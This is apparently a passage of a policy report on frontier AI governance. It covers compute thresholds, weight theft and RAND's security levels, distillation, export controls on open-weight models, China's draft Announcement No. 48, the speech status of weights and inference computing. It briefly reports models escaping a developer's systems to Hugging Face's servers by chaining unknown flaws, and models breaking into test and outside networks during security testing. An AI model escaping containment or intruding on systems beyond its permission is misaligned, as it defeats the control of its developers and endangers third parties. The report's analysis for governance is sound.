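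A compromise called *effective compute* multiplies a model's training compute by the efficiency gained since some reference model. If efficiency had improved ninefold, the example of 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations would count as about 3.2 × 10²⁶ and cross the American threshold. Using effective compute would keep the threshold closer to a fixed level of ability. But officials would have to agree on a measure of performance to calculate it, and developers might have to reveal trade secrets. Heim and Koessler advise against using it in regulation for now.

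Hooker proposes examining the top 5% to 10% of each year's models, ranked by an index that combines compute with tests of particular risks. Regulators would have a manageable workload and would not have to keep revising a numerical threshold. But developers could not know before training whether their model would make the list, and a dangerous model could escape examination because many others ranked higher. An advantage of the index is that officials would have to decide openly which risks they care about.

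Company size is easier to check. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, supporters of the FRONTIER Act say that tying its heavier duties to research and development spending lets smaller innovators avoid needless red tape. Revenue and spending show reasonably well which companies can afford an audit, but they are a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. As training gets cheaper, more companies with revenue below $500 million will be able to train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. California would then require them to report on new models and incidents but not to publish a safety framework.

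It makes sense for regulators to use training compute to identify large training runs early, tests to decide what safeguards a model needs, and company size to decide how much paperwork its developer must do. They also need the power to regulate a model below the compute threshold when tests show that it is dangerous. European law comes closest to this arrangement, although its compute threshold is old. The European Commission still has to find the dangerous models below the threshold, and it is more likely to notice a famous model than an obscure copy.

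California gives its officials no such power. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and that this might require another law. SB 53 itself places no duties on a developer whose only model took 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, even if that model is as good at computer attacks as GPT-6.2 Astra. It encourages reports of critical safety incidents with models below the law's compute threshold, but only from developers that have also trained, or started to train, a model above it.

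## Can a finished model be kept from being copied?

Rules on frontier models depend on whoever holds the weights to carry them out. A developer can test a model, delay its release, refuse customers or switch it off, but these measures work only while nobody else has a copy or a good imitation. Thieves can steal the weights, a competitor can imitate the model by training another model on its answers (distillation), or the developer can publish the weights.

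### Theft

To use a stolen model, a thief needs the file of weights, software to run it and some AI chips. The software is easy to get because much of the code for running large models is public. Every group of servers that runs the model for customers holds the file, so there are many copies of a popular hosted model. Encrypting the file in storage helps less than it would for most secrets, because the chips need the decrypted weights to run the model.

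*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to get at a model's weights. An attacker might steal an employee's password, exploit a software flaw, bribe an engineer or tamper with equipment before delivery. The report also proposes five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker it should stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough resources for one operation |
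|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | One professional hacker | Several weeks and $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten experts, several months and $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state, in a routine operation | 100 people, a year and $10 million |
| 5 | Leading state, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years and $1 billion |

RAND thought that nobody could yet reach level 5 and that a developer would probably need help from national security agencies to get there. It advised developers to keep fewer copies, let fewer people near them and limit how fast data can leave the servers. The last measure works because weights are bulky. Through a connection capped at 10 megabits per second, the 2 terabytes of a trillion-parameter model would take:

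1.6 × 10¹³ bits ÷ 10⁷ bits per second ≈ 18 days

A thief who first compressed the weights from 16 bits to 4 would need less than five days to copy them out, but the model would lose some quality. In May 2025, Anthropic announced limits on how fast data can leave its systems and a rule requiring two people to approve certain kinds of access. It said its protections were not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or a state that specifically targeted the company, so its stated aim was roughly RAND's level 3.

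It is hard to tell whether developers reach even the security levels they aim for, because a skilful theft may leave no trace. Some leaks came from people who had permission to use the model. Approved researchers passed on Meta's LLaMA in 2023, and in January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked one of the French company's models.

AI has since made RAND's budgets look out of date. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed $168 to take over the Zero Energy test network, which is well within the budget RAND assigned to an amateur, although a developer with staff watching its network would be a harder target. The July incident at OpenAI is a less artificial example. According to *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026), the models reached Hugging Face's servers by chaining together several previously unknown flaws. They were getting out of a developer's systems rather than into them,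 but a thief has to move data across the same kind of boundary.

A government can require better security to prevent a model's theft, as the EU's AI Act does, and can try to keep chips from anyone who steals one.

### Distillation

A competitor can copy much of what a hosted model does without obtaining its weights. It sends the model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Worked solutions are more useful than bare answers because they give the student model an example of every step. The competitor can also use the hosted model to grade the student model's attempts, then use the grades in reinforcement learning.

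DeepSeek's 2025 report on R1 describes training smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written with R1's help. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%. One of these distilled models, with 32 billion parameters, about a twentieth of R1's size, scored 72.6%. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning instead of distillation scored 47%.

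DeepSeek had R1's full reasoning to train on. American companies usually hide or summarise their models' reasoning, so an outsider would probably transfer less of a model's ability. The copy also has to start from a capable base model, and a good score in mathematics doesn't show that it has the original's other skills.

The accusations of 2026 involve far more material. Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, as Stout recounts. If each answer averaged 1,000 tokens, the total would be 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the text on which DeepSeek trained V3. Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on all of it would take:

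6 × 100 billion × 16 billion ≈ 10²² FLOP

That is a thousandth of the European compute threshold. Distillation on this scale can teach an already trained model to reason, write code or use tools, but it could not replace the main training run.

On 22 July 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model on an industrial scale, using a platform designed to avoid detection. He said Moonshot had also used export-controlled Nvidia servers in Thailand. If both claims are true, the company got past a chip control and a developer's access rules to build the same model.

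China's Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) responded that the United States was stigmatising Chinese companies, sanctioning them on "fabricated grounds", and turning technology and trade into political tools.

Even if Kratsios is right, nobody has shown publicly how much of K3's ability came from Fable. K3 still trailed the best closed models by a wide margin in the July security tests, so distillation had not closed that gap. One possible reason is that a distiller can't collect examples of attacks that the hosted model refuses to write.

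Stout argues that the provider is best placed to stop distillation because it can see payments, account creation and patterns in the questions. This is still difficult because each account's use can look ordinary. Spread evenly, 16 million exchanges come to about 670 per account, or fewer than two a day over a year. The provider has to work out that thousands of accounts belong to the same customer. It can make distillation slower and more expensive, but any useful answer it gives a customer could also be used as training material.

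### What the law can reach after publication

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control of the copies. Users can also get around the model's safeguards, for example by training it a little further (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*). *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese model without its safeguards how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and it answered. The answer does not prove that the method would work, but a provider hosting the model could have blocked the question.

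In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still help if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. These might be the decision to publish a model, the firms that host it or the chips that run it.

A government has the most power over the decision to publish a model, but only if the developer is within its jurisdiction. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, and cites an estimate by the British AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones in computer security. If the United States ordered a developer not to publish a dangerous model, a Chinese developer might therefore release something similar about half a year later. Companies could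 use that time to repair software, but the order would not stop the capability from spreading.

Hosting firms are easier to find. MacCarthy points out that most people get published models from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's servers, and that an American ban could reach all of these companies. He compares such a ban with laws against guns and child pornography, which governments enforce even though some people break them. The technology journalist Tony Peng objects that "bad actors abroad would simply download them" while American companies lost access. Both are probably right about different users, since a bank won't run a banned model but, judging by LLaMA's history, anyone determined to get a set of weights can find it.

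Chips are the remaining physical requirement. Compressed to 4 bits each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory:

1,400 ÷ 80 = 17.5 chips

In practice an operator would use perhaps three servers with eight chips each, to leave room for users' conversations. At $2 an hour per chip, the rental price DeepSeek used in its V3 accounts, 24 chips cost $48 an hour. A hobbyist can't run K3 at home, but a criminal group can easily afford to rent enough chips for a day. Chips are a much greater obstacle for a state that wants to run thousands of copies at once. They are hardly an obstacle for small models, since a model with 10 billion parameters takes up 5 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter and runs on a good laptop.

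### The American argument over Chinese open models

Within hours of Kratsios's accusation, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and additions to the Entity List, a list of foreign companies to which Americans may not export certain goods without a licence. Some officials also suggested restricting Chinese open models. Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association led an industry campaign to defend open models. MacCarthy thinks the campaign partly explains why the government's voluntary review of frontier models apparently leaves out open-weight models, including American ones.

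Nvidia has a direct interest because it has agreed to buy Hugging Face, which would have to help enforce a ban. Some people who argue against open models have interests too. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser who favours regulating AI developers as companies, now works at OpenAI. He calls open weights "inherently decelerationist" because free models discourage investment in better ones. Stout replies that companies still invest around free software such as Linux, and that an American firm can compete by doing a job better or more cheaply. He adds that a ban would protect a few large American companies from competition.

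Existing legal tools are poorly suited to restricting downloads of a published model. An Entity List designation limits what Americans may send to Moonshot, but not what they may download from it. Export rules generally don't cover published software. A ban under emergency economic powers would run into an exemption for "informational materials", which helped block parts of the government's TikTok restrictions in 2020. Stout expects measures against services and transactions to survive in court more easily than a ban on a free file.

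MacCarthy also opposes a general ban on open models, but wants them to face the same tests as closed ones and to be banned if they fail. His example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a hosted model that got into an outside company's systems during security testing. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, and he sees no reason why that should excuse it from testing. His argument is strong because a developer cannot correct a mistake after publication. He admits that the rules would need international cooperation, particularly from China.

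Other writers would rather compete. Hedlin wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority so it does not cede this part of the market. Schiffer's *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power* (2026) argues that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI. American policy has also given other countries a reason to want open models. After the June order cut off allied users of Anthropic's models, Woodward and Rogoyski advised smaller states to keep open-weight models as a hedge, while warning that these are more exposed to politics than people assume.

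### China's Announcement No. 48

Beijing also worries about losing control of models. In July 2026, its Commerce Ministry was reportedly discussing export controls on closed and open models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, and considering tougher criminal penalties for distilling Chinese models, according to FDD (2026). Webster (2026) wrote in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government had not decided how to balance openness with control. Xi Jinping had called for both in a July speech.

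On 16 October, China's ministries of commerce and science published a draft, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (MOFCOM, 2026), that would add 40 technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted technology exports. Twenty-three of them concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. The draft has three tests for large models: 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, two trillion parameters and a place among the top-ranked models. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) emphasises the ranking.

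The compute figure is the same as in the American laws. The parameter test is easy to apply to a published model because anyone with the file can check the number, and Kimi K3 is well above the threshold. But size is a poor guide to ability. A test based on rank keeps up with the frontier without new legislation, much like Hooker's proposal to examine the top few percent of models, but a developer cannot know before training where its model will rank.

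The ministry explained which activities would count as exports to two reporters from the state news agency Xinhua, Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*. For a model on the restricted list, the main cases are:

| What the company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Installs the model locally abroad | Technology export, which needs a licence |
| Installs it on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
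| Publishes it as open source | Automatic licence |
| Sells access over a network | Not an export of the model |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' devices | Not an export of the model |

The controls exclude technology that is already public. The draft therefore controls the movement of weights but not hosted access. In June, the US government instead treated access to a hosted model as an export, a claim that Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes as novel.

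China's draft would make it easier for a Chinese company to publish its weights for anyone to use than to sell them to one foreign customer. *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises the Diffusion Rule's exemption for published weights on similar grounds. The Chinese draft does at least require developers to apply before publishing, which gives officials a record and a chance to object.

The draft treats some dangerous uses more strictly. It would ban exports of technology for generating and altering malicious code with AI, and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws with AI. The ministry said it feared non-state groups could use such tools against critical infrastructure. In an interview published by ifeng, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the ministry's spokesperson said the revision was not aimed at any country and promised to remove technologies from the list once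 they were no longer advanced.

One duty that took effect at once requires companies to register the recipient, destination, purpose and expected value with the Commerce Ministry before exporting any of the listed technologies. It covers sales and licences to foreigners, as well as foreign takeovers of the technology's owner. It also applies to exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October. The comment period closed on 15 November, and registration remains compulsory until the revised list takes effect.

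### The encryption controls of the 1990s

American officials have tried before to stop software from spreading. Until 1996, US law treated strong encryption as a munition, and companies generally had to weaken the products they sold abroad. Many used 40-bit keys, which allow about 1.1 trillion combinations. In 1995, a French student with access to about 120 workstations took eight days to break a message encrypted with a 40-bit key.

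Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP, released in 1991, soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal investigators pursued Zimmermann for three years and then dropped the case. Meanwhile, MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, which people could legally export and scan back into a computer. The government lifted most of its restrictions on exporting encryption in January 2000.

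Open weights resemble PGP in that copying costs almost nothing, foreigners produce their own, and a ban restricts law-abiding companies most. Still, the encryption controls meant that ordinary foreign customers received weak products by default for years, although anyone determined could get a strong one. A ban on hosting certain models would probably also affect ordinary users more than determined ones.

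A frontier model resembles encryption software less before publication than after. A good programmer could write an encryption program from published mathematics, so keeping one copy secret achieved little. Recreating a frontier model's weights from a research paper requires paying for the training, so security and release decisions matter much more for models.

K3 also needs much more hardware than PGP, which ran on a 1991 home computer. Running K3 takes about two dozen of the chips that governments already control, whereas encryption had no similar physical bottleneck. Controlling the chips gives governments some influence over large-scale use of a published model, but it won't stop someone from running a single copy, because renting the chips is cheap. That influence also shrinks whenever developers fit the same abilities into a smaller model.

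### Are weights speech?

The encryption fight raised the question in American courts of whether the First Amendment protects source code. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, holding that the program's source code was speech under the First Amendment. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In 2000 another appeals court, in *Junger v. Daley*, also held that the First Amendment protects source code.

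*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that these cases don't help developers much. Programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other, but weights mainly give instructions to a machine, and nobody reads a trillion numbers to learn how a model works. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that a model's output is hard to see as one human communicating with another, since it may include opinions that everyone at the company rejects. The article still allows that weights may have some First Amendment protection.

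Another Lawfare article takes the opposite view, arguing that language models have a claim to be "pure speech" because developers build them from expression in order to produce expression. A restriction would then face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling reason and use the narrowest means available. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, defends protection for outputs on two other grounds, that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source and that developers make editorial choices when they select training data and design safeguards.

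Americans' right to receive information matters for Chinese models because Moonshot cannot easily claim constitutional rights of its own. In 1965, in a case about the magazine *Peking Review*, the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to request foreign communist propaganda before the post office would deliver it. But in January 2025 the Court upheld the law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or close it in the United States, accepting the government's concern about data collection. A ban on a Chinese model would be more likely to survive in court if officials defended it with evidence of security risks rather than objections to what the model says.

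Rozenshtein has the better argument about the file itself, in part because most people who download weights want a working tool, but that argument would not settle every case. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights, yet classify limits on open release as a prior restraint, an order that stops speech in advance and that courts view with particular suspicion. The two positions are compatible if an order to withhold weights also blocks code, research or generated text that the Constitution does protect.

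Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech and would build First Amendment protections into any licensing system from the start. In older film licensing cases, the Supreme Court required officials to decide quickly, justify a refusal and go promptly to a judge. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders, which can last 45 days, would fall short of that standard for most companies, but the bill lets a developer with a constitutional claim go to court immediately. Developers would therefore have a good reason to argue that their weights are speech, even if they expected to lose.

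## What changes when computing moves from training to deployment

Chip controls and training-compute thresholds are both based on the assumption that a single enormous training run is the decisive event in AI. Companies also need chips to run their finished models, and that need has grown very fast. As a model's usefulness depends more on how much someone can run it, governments have to pay more attention to the total stock of chips, and they learn less from checking a model once before release.

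### Where the computing goes

The final training run, which legal thresholds are meant to measure, is a small part of a developer's spending on computing. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about $5 billion worth of computing for research and development in 2024, and that about $500 million of this went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, generating synthetic training data and other research.

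Inference for customers is a separate cost from training. Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* first reported OpenAI's audited accounts, and TechSpot compares 2024 with 2025. Cape Fear Advisors' *OpenAI, adding it up* gives the company's payments to Microsoft, which was then its main supplier of computing. Epoch AI relies on press reports for its Anthropic figures.

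| Company and year | Research and training | Serving customers | Serving as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI 2024, all costs | $7.8 billion | $2.7 billion | 25% |
| OpenAI 2025, all costs | $19.2 billion | $7.5 billion | 28% |
| OpenAI 2025, payments to Microsoft | $10.6 billion | $6.1 billion | 36% |
| Anthropic 2025, computing only | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |

The first two rows include salaries and other costs, so they probably understate the share of computing that goes to customers. Research was still the largest item in every row. OpenAI's cost of serving customers nearly tripled in a year, but its research costs grew almost as fast.

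The figures for 2026 are larger and harder to divide between training and deployment. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Sacra, an investment research firm, notes that this total covers more than serving customers' requests. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, complain that the company's filing gives neither the number of tokens its models processed nor the cost per token.

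Inference has probably caught up with research in Anthropic's computing spending, or come close. In 2025, the company spent about 60 cents on inference for each dollar of revenue. At that rate, inference would have cost $10.2 billion on the $17.0 billion of sales in the third quarter of 2026, more than the company's whole computing bill. The cost per dollar of revenue must therefore have fallen, but research would still have the larger share of spending only if that cost had fallen below about 29 cents.

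OpenAI, by contrast, will spend less than a third of its 2026 computing budget on customers' requests if two forecasts hold. Sacra puts the company's inference costs at $8.4 billion in 2025 and projects $14.1 billion for 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026.

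### Why inference takes more computing

The simplest reason computing is moving from training to deployment is that AI companies have more customers. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, according to Epoch AI (2026). Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them grew 3.4-fold. Serving more customers raises costs without improving individual answers.

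A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it replies. Longer reasoning improves answers, but each extra token needs more arithmetic. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites research suggesting that using ten times as much inference on a task can help as much as using three to ten times as much computing in the main training run. The gains often level off after inference has grown a few hundredfold or a few thousandfold. They are largest where someone can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming.

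Companies also run many agents at once. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents found the solution in 88 hours.

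Reinforcement learning adds inference to training itself, because the model has to write its attempts before the developer can adjust the weights. Writing a token takes 2 FLOP per active parameter and learning from it takes another 6, so writing accounts for a quarter of the arithmetic if the developer uses every attempt. But chips are less efficient when they write, because they spend much of the time waiting for memory. If they work at a quarter of the efficiency, writing takes as long as 8 FLOP of ordinary training would:

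8 ÷ (8 + 6) ≈ 57% of the chips' time

If the developer discards three of every four attempts, the share rises to 84%. Ord reports that in developing Grok 4, xAI used roughly as much computing for reinforcement learning as for the main training run. Much of what companies count as research is therefore inference, and a chip that is good only at inference can still help train a model.

### How many agents one cluster can run

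Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. During training, its cluster sustains:

10²⁶ ÷ 8.64 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

That takes about 35,000 H100s at a third of their full speed. When training ends, the developer can use the same chips to run the model. Assume that they manage a quarter of their training efficiency, that the model has 100 billion active parameters, so each token takes 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP, and that each agent writes 50 tokens per second:

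(1.2 × 10¹⁹ × ¼) ÷ (2 × 10¹¹ × 50) ≈ 290,000 agents

The result is about eight agents per chip. It moves in direct proportion to most of the assumptions:

| Change to one assumption | Agents at once |
|---|---|
| No change | 290,000 |
| Training took 200 days, so the cluster is half as large | 145,000 |
| 25 billion active parameters | 1.2 million |
| 400 billion active parameters | 72,000 |
| Half the training efficiency | 580,000 |
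| A tenth of the training efficiency | 116,000 |
| 200 tokens per second per agent | 72,000 |
| Each agent reads 128,000 tokens for every 1,000 it writes, instead of 8,000 | About 7,000 |

The change in speed matters less than it seems, because 72,000 fast agents write as much in total as 290,000 slower ones. Agents also spend time waiting for programs to finish, and the operator can run more agents in those gaps.

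The last row makes the biggest difference. To generate each token, a chip has to read the model's weights and a stored record of everything the agent has processed so far. Epoch AI calculated that Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could together generate 20 billion tokens per second on the shorter requests, but only 500 million on the longest, a 40-fold drop. An agent that works for hours on a large program can easily accumulate that much text. Operators can avoid some of the slowdown by keeping the record in memory between steps, so the drop for a well-run fleet is probably smaller.

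For short requests, the assumption of a quarter looks cautious. Epoch AI adjusted its calculation to match 111 real tests and estimated that a rack of 72 Blackwell chips could generate 400,000 tokens per second running Kimi K2.6, which has about a third as many active parameters as the model in this example. Adjusted for the smaller model and faster chips, that is equivalent to about 700 tokens per second for each H100, compared with about 410 here. The newer chips also benefit from 4-bit arithmetic, which the H100 lacks, so the two figures are reasonably close.

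A developer can put a very large number of copies of a model to work as soon as training ends. Ord cites Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of "millions" of copies and notes that longer reasoning reduces the number. If each task needs 100 times as much inference, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks.

By the same calculation, a rival with the same model and one eleventh as many chips could run about 26,000 agents. A chip shortage during training would only delay the rival's model, but a shortage during deployment limits how many agents the rival can run for as long as it lasts, even if someone gives the rival the best model in the world. Eleven times as many agents rarely get eleven times as much done, however, because some steps have to wait for others.

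### What a chip control has to count

The size of a country's largest cluster matters less for deployment than for training. The chips in a training run have to communicate with each other, but agents working for different customers don't, so they can run in separate data centres. Fourteen data centres the size of Huawei's site at Horinger, each with 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, could serve about as many people as Colossus 2. China's lack of a giant cluster therefore limits its use of AI less than its training of new models.

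Smuggling chips also becomes more useful. A single eight-chip server adds almost nothing to a frontier training run unless it is used with thousands of others, but it can start running agents or models that answer questions on the day it arrives.

Ord concludes that chip export controls and data centre monitoring are likely to become less effective at controlling the spread of AI, because many more operators can supply inference than can train a frontier model. This weakens any rule that depends on watching a few very large sites. But he also argues that who holds a model's weights will matter less, and who can get computing power to run them will matter more. That strengthens the case for limiting a country's total supply of chips, although such a limit is also harder to enforce.

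CEPA, a Washington think tank, treats a large allocation of chips as a strategic resource, comparing the right to buy hundreds of thousands of them to an agreement on military bases or nuclear cooperation rather than to an ordinary export licence. The comparison fits deployment well because the buyer gets computing capacity it can use for years.

Older chips hold their value for running models. Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, which consists mostly of H100s and H200s, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of that year, according to Epoch AI. A rule that keeps only the newest generation from China would still let it buy chips that leading American companies compete for. Because older chips stay useful, those already in China, legal or smuggled, will keep running models long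 after better chips appear.

Operations per second don't fully measure the capacity to run AI agents. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier. Faster memory in new chips would help only those who can buy them, but better software could also help operators with old chips. Either improvement makes a fixed limit on operations less restrictive.

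### The H20

Nvidia's H20 exposed this gap in the rules. To fit the October 2023 limits on total processing performance (TPP), which ignored memory speed, Nvidia cut the chip's arithmetic but gave it faster memory than the H100:

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 989 trillion | 148 trillion |
| TPP | 15,800 | 2,370 |
| Memory speed | 3.35 terabytes per second | 4.0 terabytes per second |
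| Memory | 80 gigabytes | 96 gigabytes |

The H20's TPP was just below 2,400, the threshold at which another part of the rule would have applied. By this legal measure, it had about 15% of the H100's performance. That is a fair comparison for training, where the cluster in the example would need about 235,000 H20s instead of 35,000 H100s.

The order reverses when chips write tokens. When memory speed is the only limit, an H20 can write about 1.2 times as many tokens as an H100, so about 29,000 H20s could run the same 290,000 agents. Real results fall between these extremes. A chip processes all the tokens of a prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then writes the answer one token at a time, which takes a lot of memory traffic. The H20 is slow at reading prompts but fast at writing answers, so it suits models that reason at length. An operator with a few better chips can use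 those to read the prompts.

The published rule left out a chip's memory speed and the speed of its connections to other chips, and this omission became more important when reasoning models arrived. OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Nvidia's H20, which had been on sale in China for months, was well suited to running these models and to generating the trial answers they learn from. The US government began to control the omitted features in April 2025, when it required a licence for the H20. Nvidia told investors that the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory speed or connection speed.

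The January 2026 licensing policy of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets a memory speed limit of 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H20 and the more powerful H200, whose memory speed is 4,800, both fall below this limit, so the policy allows case-by-case sales of chips that are very good at inference.

In the 2028 forecast, Huawei has one eleventh of Nvidia's supply of high-bandwidth memory but only about 1% of its computing power. If Huawei's memory is about as fast as Nvidia's, its disadvantage in work that depends on memory could be closer to 11-fold than 100-fold. So if Chinese companies mainly want to run models, controls on memory and the tools for making it deserve at least as much attention as controls on chips' computing power.

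### What a check before release can miss

Testing a model before release works best if its ability is fixed at that point. With longer reasoning, ability also depends on how much inference a user buys. Ord told the 80,000 Hours podcast that this ends a period in which nearly everyone used the same AI, and pointed out that OpenAI had introduced a tier that cost ten times as much.

A tester therefore has to decide how much to spend on each attempt. Suppose an attacker spends 100 times as much as the tester did. If each tenfold increase is worth three to ten times as much training, the attacker gets the equivalent of a model with 9 to 100 times the training compute. With training compute growing fourfold a year, that equals:

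log 9 ÷ log 4 ≈ 1.6 years, to log 100 ÷ log 4 ≈ 3.3 years

A test that uses little computing could thus understate a model's ability by two or three years of progress in training. This is close to a worst case, since performance often levels off sooner. But Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the token limit in its April test. European guidance already asks developers to consider inference when they assess a model. Evaluators could also publish results at several levels of computing, so that officials can see whether more would still improve performance.

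The philosopher Toby Ord first argued in February 2025, in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, that rapid growth of inference in deployment would lower the importance of open-weight models and of securing closed ones. The October version says "somewhat lower". Anyone who steals or downloads a model still has to pay for inference, which is most of the cost at a large scale. But longer reasoning allows more models to produce a single excellent answer, including older models whose weights are already public. Ord's example is information about chemical or biological weapons.

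Commentators have mostly accepted the point about thresholds. Gradient Flow's *AI Governance at the Crossroads* calls inference a "blind spot" in existing rules. Ansari would keep training thresholds as a first filter but add separate controls on running models, because tools and memory can also turn a modest model into a capable agent.

The 2026 tests suggest that the argument should not be taken much further. Ord's deployment scenario assumes that the underlying models stay at about the level of GPT-5 or improve slowly, so that most new ability comes from extra inference. In the Zero Energy test, both Astra models succeeded where GPT-5.6 Sol had failed, and the newer one did so at less than half the cost of the older. Training had improved the models, so a check on each new one before release would have caught that jump, though it might have missed what users with larger budgets could do.

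Inference during training raises a different problem, because the improvement happens before any release. Ord describes a cycle in which a developer improves a model's answers with a great deal of inference, trains a new model to produce equally good answers without the extra inference, and repeats. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go in this way. It reached a rating of 5,185 when it searched through possible moves, compared with a little over 3,000 for the best human players. Without the search, it played at 3,055, about the level of a human professional. As of October 2025, Ord knew of no laboratory that had made the full cycle work for language models.

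A developer could improve its best model a great deal internally while outsiders saw only the older public version. Ord says that the European law counts the computing used in this process but requires oversight only when the developer puts the model on the market. Ansari cites legal work in which Matteo Pistillo interprets the law as also covering most internal use, though regulators have yet to work out what that means for running models. Under either interpretation, a government that wants to know about such progress needs information from inside the company, because a test at release would come too late.

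### Cheap attacks and large fleets

GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run against Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, enough to rent five or six H100s for that long at $2 an hour each. An attacker running a private copy of a model the size of Kimi K3 would need 24 chips, which would cost about $740 for the same time. No plausible limit on chips can keep that much computing power from a criminal group, let alone a state.

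The Navier–Stokes proof takes much more computing. At eight agents per chip, 10,000 agents need about 1,200 H100s, and running them for 88 hours would cost about $210,000. If the agents had to keep very long records in memory, the 40-fold penalty would raise this to about 48,000 chips and $8.5 million. OpenAI's model may also be much larger than the one in the example. Most universities could not afford such a project, but a leading Chinese company could, even under strict controls, though it could not run hundreds of them at once.

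The same assumptions give rough figures for other work:

| Work | H100s needed | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| One network takeover like those in the British test | 5 or 6 | 15 hours |
| A thousand such takeovers | 350 | 10 days |
| Reading the messages of a billion people with a small model | 3,500 | Continuously |
| 10,000 agents on one research problem | 1,200 to 48,000 | 88 hours |
| A million agents | 120,000 to 4.8 million | Continuously |

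The surveillance figure assumes 5,000 tokens per person per day and a model with 10 billion parameters. BIS gave mass surveillance as one of its reasons for the 2022 chip rule. But a government with thousands of chips can already read text automatically on a national scale, though analysing video would take far more chips.

China had the equivalent of roughly two million H100s at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips, and its companies need most of them to serve customers and do research. Controls can therefore limit the work in the last row. A state that wanted a million agents looking for flaws in the world's software, designing weapons or doing AI research would have to take the chips from other uses. The limit probably matters most for AI research, since the agents need chips to run on and more chips for the experiments they propose.

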